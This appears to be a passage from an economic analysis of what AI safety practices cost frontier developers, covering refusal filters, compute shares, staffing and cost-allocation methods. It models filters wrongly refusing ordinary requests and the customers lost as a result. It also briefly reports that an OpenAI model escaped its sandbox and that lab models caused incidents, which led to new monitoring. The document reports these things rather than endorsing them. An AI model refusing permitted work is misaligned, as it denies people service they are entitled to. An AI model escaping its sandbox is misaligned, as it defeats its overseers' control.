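A developer can also choose a method that harms capability less. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, such as selecting better safety examples or freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* rewards the model for results that can be checked automatically and selects training examples of moderate difficulty. The survey warns that a slight loss usually remains. Still, a safety tax measured with a simple method will probably overstate the loss for a frontier developer, especially since Askell and colleagues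 found that their prompt harmed small models more than large ones.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

Outsiders can't download a frontier developer's best model and remove its safeguards, but Anthropic sells one model in two versions with identical weights, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 is available to the general public and has filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser filters and is available only to customers Anthropic has vetted.

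Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult technical tasks, and they scored 60.9% and 55.8%. This is the cleanest comparison available for a current frontier model, because the model size, training and tasks are all the same. The filters apparently lowered Fable 5.1's score by about five points. But each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the true difference could be anything from almost nothing to about ten points. In the previous versions, Mythos 5 also scored higher than Fable 5, 45% to 42%, which makes it more likely that the effect is real.

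Some of the tasks involve computational biology, so the filters probably reacted more often than they would in ordinary programming. If the blocked tasks were of average difficulty and went to Claude Opus 5, which scored 52.3%, the filters would have had to divert about 60% of all tasks to cause a five-point loss. That seems too high. Switching models halfway through may spoil a task, or much of the gap may be chance.

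The comparison leaves out the cost of safety training, which both versions received, and the compute used by the filters. Prices don't reveal it either, since Anthropic charged the same for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. (The Decoder reported that safety filters raised the cost of running Fable 5, but Fable 5 also charged twice as much per token as Claude Opus 4.8, so its higher bills are weak evidence about the filters.)

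Test scores for these models often carry the label "with fallback". When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, questions that the filters flagged could go to Claude Opus 4.8, whose answers counted towards Fable 5's score. Artificial Analysis's entry for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 has the same label, which presumably means the same thing there. Such a score describes two models combined. It includes the effect of the safeguard but doesn't show how large that effect is, which would require a score for Opus 5.5 without the safeguard.

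A rough estimate is possible when the fallback rate is known:

Loss in score = share of tasks diverted × difference between the two models on those tasks

Fable 5 scored 64.9 on Artificial Analysis's index, roughly 3.5 points above Opus 4.8, with filters diverting about 8% of its tasks to Opus 4.8. If the diverted tasks were typical, Fable 5 would have scored about 65.2 without the filters, so they lowered its score by about 0.3 points. But most of the diverted tasks were science questions, where the gap between the models may be larger. If the gap on the diverted tasks was ten points, the filters lowered the score by about 0.8 points.

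*Claude's Benchmark Problems* also reports results from Agents' Last Exam, which allow another estimate. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself, it scored 22.8%, one point behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On all tasks, including those the filters diverted, it scored 22.0%, two points behind. The diverted tasks don't seem to have been harder, because GPT-5.5 did slightly better when they were included. The filters therefore lowered Fable 5's score by about one point.

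A developer can keep most of the quality it would lose through refusals by having a good fallback model answer the blocked questions. Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and at 55.56% when each blocked question counted as a failure. On Vals AI's broader index of business tasks, the same change lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so most business customers would hardly notice the difference.

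### From refusals to revenue

Suppose a developer receives one million requests a day from 100,000 customers. Each customer pays $240 a year and uses $40 of compute. A filter wrongly refuses 0.38% of requests, which is 3,800 a day or about 1.39 million a year. In half of these cases, the customer rephrases the request and gets an answer. Each unresolved refusal has a 0.1% chance of making the customer leave, and a customer who leaves would otherwise have stayed for another year.

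1,387,000 refusals × 50% unresolved × 0.1% leave ≈ 690 lost customers

The developer loses about $166,000 in revenue, or 0.7% of the total. It doesn't have to pay for the compute these customers would have used, so its profit falls by about $139,000. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Lost profit a year |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals that remain unresolved | 10% to 90% | $28,000 to $250,000 |
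| Chance that an unresolved refusal drives the customer away | 0.01% to 1% | $14,000 to $1.4 million |
| Yearly profit per customer | $100 to $400 | $69,000 to $277,000 |

The chance that a customer leaves matters most because it is by far the least certain of the three numbers. The calculation multiplies them together, so doubling any one of them doubles the loss. If every customer pays the same amount, revenue per customer doesn't affect the share of revenue the developer loses.

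The high figure of $1.4 million assumes that refusals are spread widely. The average customer in this example gets 14 a year, but most refusals would probably go to a few groups, such as chemists. If they all went to the same 1,000 customers, the developer could lose at most those customers, or $200,000 in profit. But the loss could be much greater if those chemists worked for large companies on expensive contracts.

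The same example shows which part of the filter's cost matters more. Serving all the customers uses $4 million of compute a year.

| | January 2025 filter | January 2026 filter |
|---|---|---|
| Requests wrongly refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Profit lost with departing customers | $139,000 | $18,000 |
| Extra compute | $948,000 | about $33,000 |
| Total | $1.09 million | about $51,000 |

Compute costs nearly seven times as much as the customers lost to refusals with the older filter, but about the same with the newer one. A slightly higher chance of customers leaving would make refusals the larger cost with the newer filter. Both totals omit the incidents that the filter prevents, which the basic formula would subtract.

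An outsider could try to measure the chance of customers leaving by comparing cancellations before and after a sudden change in a filter. The biology update of August 2026 suits this comparison well because it removed most of one kind of fallback on a known date. A survey of biologists who paid for Claude, or anonymous card-payment records, might show whether fewer of them cancelled afterwards. Paying Claude users in other fields would be a useful comparison group because they saw the same price changes and rival launches but asked few biology questions that a filter could block.

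## Disclosed spending, compute and staffing

Outside tests show how a developer's safeguards affect its customers, but not what the company spends on safety research or the people who do it. Anthropic and OpenAI have published a few figures on this spending, mostly as percentages of compute. A percentage is useful only if readers know what it is a percentage of, and news reports have disagreed about that.

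### Anthropic's one-week snapshot

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, covers how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. The compute figures cover one week, 13 to 20 July. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, safety work received about 6% of the compute for AI R&D and about 12% of the compute for the R&D that AI carried out itself.

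Both percentages exclude compute used to answer customers, and probably also exclude the misuse filters that check customers' requests. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic also classified research as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. The 6% is therefore too low as a measure of all research that helps with safety.

News outlets gave the 12% three different meanings. Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of compute and uses 500 of them for AI R&D.

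| Reading of the figures | Who gave it | Safety compute in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 6% of R&D compute went to safety, and 12% of the compute for AI-driven R&D | Soni, Mint | 30 units |
| 6–12% of all compute went to safety monitoring | Ghaffary, Scripps News | 60–120 units |
| 6% of R&D compute went to safety, and AI-driven R&D used 12% of R&D compute | EconoTimes | 30 units |

The first reading is almost certainly right. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) also gives it, and dropping a few words from it could produce each of the other readings. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* referred to the company's "computing resources" without limiting them to research, and described safety work as safety monitoring, which is only one kind of safety work. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*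 did the same. An investor who relied on either article could overestimate Anthropic's safety compute two- to fourfold in this example. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported the 6% correctly but described the 12% as a measure of how much research AI does, which has nothing to do with safety.

The correct reading also implies that AI-driven R&D used at most about half of Anthropic's R&D compute that week, if AI-driven R&D is part of all AI R&D. At exactly half, the 12% of AI-driven R&D compute that went to safety would account for the whole 6% safety share of all R&D compute, and the remaining research would have had no safety compute.

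Even an accurate percentage can be hard to compare with another company's. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers regularly publish an audited breakdown of all their compute, perhaps every two weeks. In their invented example, a developer uses 21% of its compute to serve customers, 4% for misuse filters, 64% for R&D that improves capabilities and 4% for other R&D, while 7% sits idle. If the other R&D is all safety research, the developer could truthfully publish any of these figures:

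| What counts as safety | Measured against | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research | All compute | 4% |
| Research | R&D compute | 5.9% |
| Research and filters | All compute | 8% |
| Research and filters | R&D and filter compute | 11% |

Anthropic's 6% is comparable only with the second row. A rival that announced 8% might be doing less safety research.

One week may also be unrepresentative. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after its models caused several incidents, and also briefly paused its internal tests. A snapshot taken during that pause might have shown less compute going to safety, even though the pause was itself a safety measure. Repeated snapshots would help, and Anthropic plans to publish these measurements regularly and let outside evaluators monitor them.

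### What the prospectus adds

Anthropic's prospectus gives the dollar figures that the snapshot lacks. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, equal to 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that the company spent $7.33 billion on them in 2025, more than half of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses.

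The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, seen by Reuters in September, contained no figure for spending on safety research. In the draft, Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear. The basic formula subtracts the gain from safety research from the expense, which an outsider will struggle to do if the company can't say what it gains.

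Anthropic also warned that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers. The warning is weak evidence about the size of the opportunity cost, but it suggests that safety teams don't use only spare compute.

Lost sales may be another cost of safety practices. The blogger Zvi (thezvi) reports that Anthropic discusses problems with data retention for Claude Fable on page 49 of the October prospectus, and he lists them among the reasons the company's third-quarter growth disappointed. If Anthropic keeps customers' data to look for misuse, and some businesses refuse to use the model on those terms, the lost sales are a cost of a safety practice. A loss of 1% of third-quarter revenue would be $168 million, but it wouldn't appear as safety spending because the company never received the money. Zvi also blames unpopular models and strong competition,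 so the slower growth alone doesn't show how many customers objected to data retention.

### From a percentage to dollars

An outsider can combine the prospectus with the snapshot to estimate Anthropic's spending on safety compute. On one reading of the accounts, at least 73% of the compute bill paid for something other than serving customers. If all of that was R&D, and the July share held for the whole half-year:

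$8.95 billion × 73% × 6% ≈ $0.39 billion

That is about 2.4% of the company's revenue for the period. All three factors are doubtful, though.

The $8.95 billion recorded in Anthropic's accounts covers infrastructure as well as computing. This accounting cost may differ from the market value of the computing time, and it may include capacity that nobody used. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the compute that each developer uses, and warns that this differs from the capacity the developer owns, partly because developers rent so much compute.

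The 73% is the weakest of the three. It leaves $2.4 billion for serving customers, or 15 cents for each dollar of revenue, which seems low for a company whose product is computation. If serving customers cost 30 cents per dollar of revenue, R&D would have received at most 45% of the compute bill. Compute that doesn't serve customers isn't necessarily used for research, either. Some of it is idle, and some may help lawyers and sales staff with their ordinary work.

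The 6% figure comes from a week after the half-year ended. It is also a share of compute, while the estimate treats it as a share of money. An hour on an old chip costs less than an hour on a new one, and safety researchers may get the old ones, as OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly did.

| Change to the estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| None | $0.39 billion |
| Serving customers costs 30 cents per dollar of revenue | $0.24 billion |
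| A tenth of the compute assigned to R&D is idle | $0.35 billion |
| Safety research uses chips that cost half as much as the average | $0.20 billion |
| Safety's share is 9%, because some mixed work counts towards it | $0.59 billion |
| Misreading: 12% of all compute goes to safety | $1.07 billion |

The figure for the half-year is probably in the hundreds of millions of dollars. It could be as low as $39 million only if several of these factors were badly wrong in the same direction. A figure of $3.9 billion would require safety to use 60% of the R&D compute, ten times the share Anthropic reported.

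The calculation assumes that Anthropic measured its own compute honestly and classified it sensibly. Dean and Larsen want an outside auditor to verify such figures, and want developers to describe a random sample of the projects they left out of the capability total. They also suggest putting the figures in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, since a company risks more by misreporting there than in a blog post.

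### OpenAI's shifts of compute

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety after one of its models escaped its sandbox (an isolated test environment). MIT Technology Review put the shift at 5–10% of compute in September. That would be a large change, but how large again depends on which compute total the percentage refers to.

Suppose OpenAI has 1,000 units of compute, of which 600 go to R&D, including 30 for safety. If 5–10% of all compute moved to safety, safety would have 80 to 130 units. If the percentage refers only to R&D compute, safety would have 60 to 90. An outsider would also need to know whether the shift is permanent and how much of it belongs in the commercial baseline.

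The terms of a compute commitment can change between statements, as they did with OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute to the Superalignment effort. In August 2024, three months after the company closed the team, Sam Altman described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts "across the entire company", as quoted in Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* (2024). Under that wording, misuse filters and routine tests might count towards the 20%, and a team that studies future risks might get very little. Windows Central's own summary changed the minimum to a maximum by writing "up to 20%".

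OpenAI has released better evidence about what happens when a company restricts one use of its compute. On 7 August 2026, it moved its Astra model into more secure environments. In the following week, the compute assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while compute for other models rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The increase offset about 85% of the reduction.

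These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the compute in the analysis. The restriction took away 15% of the total, but other projects used most of that, so total use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI's loss depends on how valuable the other projects were compared with Astra. It lost the equivalent of about 5% of the total compute if they were worth 80% as much per unit of compute, and about 2% if they were worth just as much. Counting all the compute taken from Astra would overestimate the loss in both cases.

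### Counting safety staff

Outsiders can also estimate spending from staff lists, which they can compile without a company's help. Glass.ai, a firm that gathers data on companies from the web, counted 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 people at four developers, or about 3.4%. The companies objected to the count.

Any count of safety staff depends on deciding who works on safety. Job titles can leave out an engineer who spends one day a week on misuse filters and include someone in "trust and safety" who spends most of the week removing spam. They also miss security staff, whose work protects customer data as well as model weights, and lawyers who write safety frameworks. A count based on titles is probably too low overall, since few people have "safety" in their title and many others could do a little of the work.

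Economists have faced a similar problem in estimating what US firms spend on complying with regulation. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic used the tasks people do in each occupation to work out what share of their work was regulatory, then applied that share to their wages. They found that compliance accounted for 1.34% of the average firm's wage bill.

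Weighting each job's pay by the share of its work that is regulatory gives a better estimate of compliance costs than counting job titles. A hypothetical firm pays ten compliance officers $100,000 each and 100 accountants $80,000 each. Regulatory work makes up 90% of the officers' work and 20% of the accountants'. Compliance therefore costs the firm $0.9 million for the officers and $1.6 million for the accountants, a total of $2.5 million. An analyst who counted only people with "compliance" in their title would get $1 million.

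The same could happen at a developer. If 3.4% of its 5,000 staff have safety titles and spend 90% of their time on safety, they do the work of 153 full-time people. If everyone else spends 3% of their time on it, they add nearly as much, the equivalent of another 145 people, but outsiders can't measure that 3%. Trebbi and colleagues could use standard descriptions of occupations across the US economy, but those don't specify how much of a machine-learning engineer's week goes to testing a model for dangerous abilities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists researchers' division of their time as one of the things developers could track. If companies published that, outsiders would no longer need to guess from titles.

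Wages probably account for less of Anthropic's safety spending than compute does. The company had about 5,300 staff at the end of September, according to Zvi. If 3.4% of them worked on safety, at an assumed cost of $1 million each per year, they would cost about $90 million per half-year, less than a quarter of the estimate for compute. Including the more than 100 technical staff whom Anthropic moved to safety projects in November would raise the wage estimate by over half. Anthropic cautioned, Business Today reports, that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety because some of the research depends more on people. Headcount may be a better measure for that research.

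### Counting papers

The number of safety papers a developer publishes is a poor measure of its safety spending, although anyone can count them and the record goes back years. OpenAI's Superalignment team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, while managers were turning down its requests for compute, as Fortune (2024) reported. Someone counting papers might have assumed that the team was well funded.

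The ratio of papers to money also varies between practices. A small group with little compute can write a paper about a benchmark's flaws in a few weeks. Securing model weights against theft can occupy a large department for years and produce no papers, because publishing the details would help thieves. A company that moved money from benchmark research to security would seem to care less about safety if judged by its papers.

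The number of safety papers a developer publishes also depends on its publication policy. If it decides that its safety methods give it a commercial advantage, it may stop publishing them without reducing its spending. Outside co-authors make paper counts an even less reliable guide to spending, since a paper by one employee and nine academics may have cost the company very little.

Counts of papers and staff are more useful for tracking one research group over a short period. If a team that published ten papers a year now publishes two, and its members' profiles show that half of them have left, it has probably shrunk, though this doesn't give a dollar amount.

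### Why spending is not cost

Even a perfect record of safety spending would be wrong as an estimate of private cost, and it could be wrong in either direction.

A safety budget would include hardly any of the cost of choices that delay products or lose sales. In a reply to a critic, Dario Amodei listed choices that Anthropic had made for the sake of its principles, including very aggressive filtering of biology questions, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi agrees that the listed choices were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. The earlier estimate for a six-week delay in training ran from $80 million to $4.8 billion, so one delay could cost anywhere from a fifth to twelve times as much as half a year of safety compute.

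Spending can also overstate cost, because the developer would do some of the work anyway for commercial reasons. If half of the $0.39 billion pays for such work, safety practices cost the company only about $0.2 billion.

The opportunity cost of safety compute might be several times what the compute itself costs if the same machines could serve customers. With $2.4 billion of compute bringing in $16.3 billion of revenue, another $0.39 billion would bring in $2.6 billion at the same rate. This estimate is surely too high, since it assumes that plenty of waiting customers would pay as much as the existing ones.

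The machines could also speed up the research that makes models more capable. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Suppose Anthropic moved the 6% of its R&D compute now used for safety to capability research. Capability compute would rise from 94 to 100 units, and progress would be about 2.8% faster. Using that compute for safety therefore slows progress by about 2.7%, or ten days a year. If 3.4% of the researchers also moved to capability research, the estimated slowdown from safety work would be 4.6%, or about 17 days a year. These figures assume that safety research contributes nothing to capability, so the real slowdown is probably smaller.

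If each day costs the same as in the earlier estimate for the six-week delay, ten days would cost Anthropic between $19 million and $1.1 billion a year. Safety compute costs about $780 million a year at the rate for the first half of 2026. These are two ways of valuing the same machines, so an analyst should count only one.

Changes in spending can mislead for similar reasons. When Anthropic's researchers cut the cost of their misuse filters to about a thirtieth, filter spending per request should have fallen while protection improved. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't charge customers for the extra compute its new monitoring uses. The extra spending lowers OpenAI's profit at first. But if the monitoring lets the company resume training that would otherwise have to stay on hold, the total cost of its safety practices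 may fall even as its safety spending rises.

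## Joint costs: dividing one expense among several purposes

A guard at a data centre keeps out both thieves who want a developer's trade secrets and thieves who want a dangerous model. The guard's wage is a joint cost, an expense that serves two or more purposes and has no natural division between them. An analyst who counts the whole wage as safety spending will overstate the developer's safety costs, while one who counts none of it may leave out guards whom the developer hired only because the model is dangerous.

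Many shared expenses are not joint costs, because the developer can measure how much each purpose uses. Safety and capability researchers may use the same chips, but a chip running a safety experiment can't do anything else at the same time, so the developer can log the hours and charge them to the right team. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides all its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, and quotes Anthropic's description of its own compute as "a single, fungible pool". The guard is a joint cost because he can protect the trade secrets without protecting the model any less.

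### Security, evaluation teams and logs

A developer that cared only about profit would still protect its model weights, because a thief with a copy could sell the same product for less. It might not pay for defences against a foreign intelligence service, so those are more likely to be a safety expense. But the same locks, network monitoring and security staff serve both purposes, and a company's accounts are unlikely to show how much it spent on each.

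Evaluation teams present the same problem. One group of engineers may build the software that questions a model and scores its answers, for tests of both quality and danger. Some tests serve both purposes. For example, testing whether a model can find flaws in a program helps the developer judge how useful it would be to programmers and to hackers. Other tests, such as those of whether a model can help with biological weapons, have little commercial use.

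Developers also keep logs of what customers do. Suppose each day of records costs $10,000 a year to store. A developer's fraud team needs the last 30 days to catch people who pay with stolen cards. Its misuse team needs the last 90 days to notice someone who spreads a dangerous project over many conversations. Both teams can read the same records, so the developer spends $900,000 a year instead of the $1.2 million that separate logs would cost. It would save $600,000 a year if it stopped looking for misuse, but nothing if it stopped looking only for fraud.

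Retaining conversations may cost a developer less in storage than in sales lost to customers who object to the practice. A fraud team can often work from payment details, but a misuse team needs the text of the conversations, so any lost sales are a cost of the misuse work alone.

### Three ways to divide the bill

Suppose a developer's evaluation team costs $100 million a year. A team that tested only for safety would cost $60 million, and one that tested only for product quality would cost $80 million. Using one team for both purposes therefore saves $40 million a year.

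Safety's incremental cost is what it adds once the developer is already paying for quality tests, or 100 − 80 = 20. Its stand-alone cost is what a separate safety team would cost, or 60. Its Shapley share is the average of what it adds over both orders in which the developer could take on the two purposes. Safety adds 60 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its share is 40.

| Rule ($ million a year) | Safety | Product quality | Sum |
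|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental cost | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Stand-alone cost | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Shapley share | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Only the Shapley shares add up to the total cost. The incremental costs leave out the $40 million of work that serves both purposes, while the stand-alone costs include it twice.

The incremental figure measures what the developer would save by stopping its safety tests. It would still need most of the software, machines and managers for its quality tests, and would still spend $80 million. The basic formula compares profit with and without a practice, so it should use $20 million when the baseline is what the developer would do for commercial reasons alone. An estimate of $40 million would overstate the saving by $20 million.

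The stand-alone figure, by contrast, is what an organisation with no product to sell would have to spend on the same tests. A government institute might want to know this before setting up its own laboratory. The figure is also an upper limit on how much of a shared team's cost should be assigned to safety, since a separate team could run the safety tests for $60 million. Outsiders can sometimes estimate the figure from the prices independent testing firms charge.

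Shapley shares are useful for dividing a bill fairly, for example between two departments or between companies that share a laboratory. In the logs example, the misuse team would pay $750,000 and the fraud team $150,000, even though dropping the fraud checks would save nothing. The method needs more information as the number of purposes grows. With three purposes there are six possible orders, and the analyst has to know what every combination would cost.

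The incremental cost of safety can change while the safety tests stay the same. If the developer withdrew its product and kept the model for research, it would no longer need the quality tests, and safety's incremental cost would rise from $20 million to $60 million. Stopping the safety tests may also save less at first than later. If $8 million of the $20 million pays for a laboratory lease with a year left to run, the developer saves only $12 million in the first year.

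An outsider is unlikely to learn even the $100 million total. To estimate the $80 million, they could look at what the team cost before it began testing for dangerous abilities, or at a software company of similar size that tests only for quality. Both comparisons are rough, because the team's quality tests will have changed since then and the other company's products are different. With just the total, an analyst can conclude only that safety's incremental cost is at most $100 million, which is too loose a limit to be much use.

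### Compute that serves safety and capability

In the compute-reporting scheme by Dean and Larsen, the developer records each job's owner, chip type and hours, and gives better chips more weight so that it can add up hours on different machines. People and AI systems then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The records can show that an experiment took 1,000 hours, but someone still has to decide how to count an experiment that serves two purposes.

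Dean and Larsen count all of a project's compute as capability work if the project has any positive effect on capability, even when it also helps safety. They designed this rule to verify that companies are slowing down. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that audited reports would let a company prove how much of its compute goes to AI research. If a law capped capability research at 15% of compute, one of the levels Dean and Larsen consider, a company would be tempted to relabel some of that research as safety. Their rule makes this harder, because showing that a project helps safety doesn't remove it from the capability total.

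Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, similarly would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. Their definition exempts "narrow safety activities", but they suggest that regulators could drop the exemption if it proved too hard to judge. A company's reported safety share would then be zero, however much safety research it did.

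A good rule for limiting capability research can be a poor one for estimating what safety costs. In Dean and Larsen's example, the developer later trains its models on some of the answers it gives customers. Those answers take 2% of its compute, which Dean and Larsen add to the 64% for capability research. But if the developer stopped training on the answers, customers would still want them, so it would save none of that 2%. The incremental cost of using the answers for capability research is therefore close to zero, apart from the training itself.

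Anthropic used a less strict rule for its own snapshot. According to Soni, the company called its 6% and 12% figures conservative because it counted work as capability if the work helped safety and capability equally. Work that helped safety more than capability presumably counted as safety, whereas Dean and Larsen would count it as capability.

Suppose a developer uses 4% of its research compute on work that helps only safety, 2% on work that mostly helps safety but also improves capability, 3% on work that helps both equally, 6% on work that mostly helps capability but also improves safety, and 85% on work that helps only capability. These numbers are invented so that Anthropic's rule gives 6%. The last column multiplies each share by the $6.5 billion that the earlier estimate assigned to Anthropic's research compute in the first half of 2026.

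| What counts as safety work | Safety share | Cost for the half-year |
|---|---|---|
| Work with no capability benefit (Dean and Larsen) | 4% | $0.26 billion |
| Work that helps safety more than capability (Anthropic) | 6% | $0.39 billion |
| Work that helps safety at least as much as capability | 9% | $0.59 billion |
| Work with any safety benefit | 15% | $0.98 billion |

The safety share almost quadruples from the top row to the bottom, although the developer does the same research in all four. Anthropic's rule gives a smaller share than the last two rows but a larger one than the first.

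If the developer stopped working on safety, it would save between the 4% and the 15%, depending on which mixed projects it would continue for their capability benefits. It would probably drop most projects that mainly helped safety and keep most that mainly helped capability, so in this example Anthropic's rule gives a figure closer to the incremental cost than Dean and Larsen's does.

Neither rule measures that cost directly, because both classify work by its effects, while the cost depends on why the developer did the work. Suppose a safety experiment unexpectedly leads to a better way of training models. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, the whole experiment would count as capability work, even if the developer would never have run it without a safety team.

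Dean and Larsen's wording also leaves some room for judgement. They count work with "any positive capabilities effects" as capability work, but elsewhere define the other category as research with minimal effects on capability, so a project with a tiny effect could go in either. They think strong auditing could limit the error in such disclosures to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If they mean 6% of all compute, that is larger than the 4% their example developer uses for non-capability research. An auditor could then check a cap on capability research well enough and still have little idea how much safety research the company did.

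A classification rule can also change which research a company chooses to do. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) is about how regulators can count compute in ways that companies can't easily game and that don't discourage responsible risk management. Under a tight cap, Dean and Larsen's rule could discourage some of that risk management, because a safety project that slightly improved capability would use up part of the company's allowance. The company might drop it for a project with no capability benefit, even if the first did more for safety. Gan's model suggests a related difficulty for regulators. In the model, fixing safety's share of compute before anyone knows how well safety research will work does little harm, unless that research also advances capability.

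A share of compute also leaves out wages, whichever rule is used to calculate it. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That makes sense when the concern is slowing AI progress, but an evaluation team could cost $100 million a year in wages and use hardly any chips.

### What factory accounts leave out

Joshi, Krishnan and Lave (2001), in *Estimating the Hidden Costs of Environmental Regulation*, tested whether companies' accounts capture the full cost of another kind of protective work, pollution control. Using data from 55 steel mills, they compared total cost with the visible cost of environmental rules, meaning the cost the mills' accountants had labelled as environmental. An extra $1 of visible cost went with an extra $10–11 of total cost, so $9–10 was hidden in other accounts. They then interviewed corporate managers and plant accountants to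 follow up on this result.

Some of the cost could be recorded under other categories or not recorded. For example, a mill that installs a dust filter may record the purchase as environmental, the extra electricity as energy and the supervisor's time as management. If it stops production for a week to fit the filter, the lost sales won't appear as an expense.

Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (1998), in *The Cost of Environmental Protection*, reached a very different result. They used a large set of records that followed individual factories over several years, with environmental spending from a survey that the US Census Bureau ran from 1973 to 1994. They then estimated how a factory's other production costs changed when it reported another dollar of environmental spending:

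Change in total cost = $1 + change in other production costs

If the other costs don't change, the reported dollar is accurate. If they rise by $9, the true cost is $10, and if they fall by 30 cents, it is 70 cents. Morgenstern and colleagues focused on the four industries with the largest share of pollution spending. In plastics, oil refining and steel, they found no statistically significant difference between reported and true costs. In pulp and paper, factories had overstated their costs.

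Reported spending can overstate the cost when environmental work reduces other expenses. A factory may recover a chemical it used to throw away, or redesign a process so that it produces less waste and runs more cheaply. Morgenstern and colleagues add that a factory that has to stop a production line for environmental work can carry out other repairs at the same time, avoiding a second stoppage. A developer that delays a training run to improve security might likewise use the time to fix faults in its training software.

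Morgenstern and colleagues also studied steel and found no significant hidden cost there, so the choice of industry doesn't explain their disagreement with Joshi and colleagues. The method of comparison probably explains much of it. Suppose an old mill has total costs of $120 million, including $4 million of environmental spending, and a new mill of the same size has total costs of $100 million, including $2 million of environmental spending. The old mill spends $2 million more on the environment and $20 million more in total, which looks like $10 of total cost for every $1 of environmental spending, but worn-out furnaces could explain both differences. If each mill then raises its environmental spending by $1 million and its total cost also rises by $1 million, comparing each mill with its own earlier costs gives $1 of total cost for every $1 of environmental spending.

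Morgenstern and colleagues followed factories over time in this way, allowing for each factory's lasting characteristics. When they pooled the same data without that allowance, the estimates were higher in every industry and suggested that reported spending understated the true cost. They think the higher figures are wrong because they don't account for differences in factories' age, location and management. They make the same criticism of a 1997 study by Joshi, Lave and two other colleagues, which put the total cost at $7–12 per reported dollar. The 2001 ratio is similar enough that the criticism may well apply to it too.

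The 1997 study also shows how a small percentage can become a large ratio. In that study, a 1% rise in a mill's environmental spending went with a 0.3% rise in its total cost. For a mill with $3 million of environmental spending and total costs of $100 million, an extra $30,000 of environmental spending would go with an extra $300,000 of total cost, or $10 for every $1. If the mill had spent $4 million on the environment, the same percentages would give $7.50 for every $1.

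Following factories over time can miss some costs. If a rule makes a factory less flexible in every year of the data, the method treats the loss as a lasting characteristic of the factory and leaves it out. Morgenstern and colleagues also caution that their results vary a lot between industries and are uncertain for each one. Their finding is better evidence that true costs aren't generally ten times reported costs than that the two are exactly equal.

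These results are a reason not to estimate an AI developer's safety costs by multiplying its safety spending by a ratio from another industry. The steel figures describe the effect of an extra dollar, so they wouldn't give the total cost even if they applied to AI. Comparing safety spending and total costs across developers would repeat the problem with the two mills, because both are usually higher at larger developers.

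Morgenstern and colleagues say the ideal test would impose stricter rules on a random group of factories and compare them with the rest. A developer could run a similar test on its own staff by requiring a randomly chosen half of its research teams to get a second person's approval before using model weights, then comparing how much work the two groups finished. The comparison would capture the effects of waiting and lost flexibility, which never appear in a security budget.

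## Safety work that also improves the product

Some safety work brings in money as well as costing it. The net cost of a practice is what remains after subtracting that gain:

Net cost = gross cost − commercial gain

Gross cost is everything the developer gives up for the practice, including lost sales. The commercial gain can come from a better product, more trust from buyers, or fewer incidents to pay for. Net cost is gross cost minus commercial gain. It equals the private cost c − b in the keep-or-drop inequality, but here the benefit b is split into parts that need different evidence.

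The misuse filter from the first section had a gross cost of $26 million and saved $16 million in expected incident costs, so its net cost was $10 million. Suppose some hospitals buy only from developers with such a filter, and their contracts bring in $12 million of profit. The filter then has a net gain of $2 million. But if every rival installs the same filter, the hospitals can buy from any of them, and much of the $12 million may disappear. The $16 million in savings wouldn't shrink for this reason.

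A developer that cared only about profit would adopt a filter with a negative net cost, so the filter belongs in the commercial baseline and running it involves no sacrifice for safety.

### Training from human feedback

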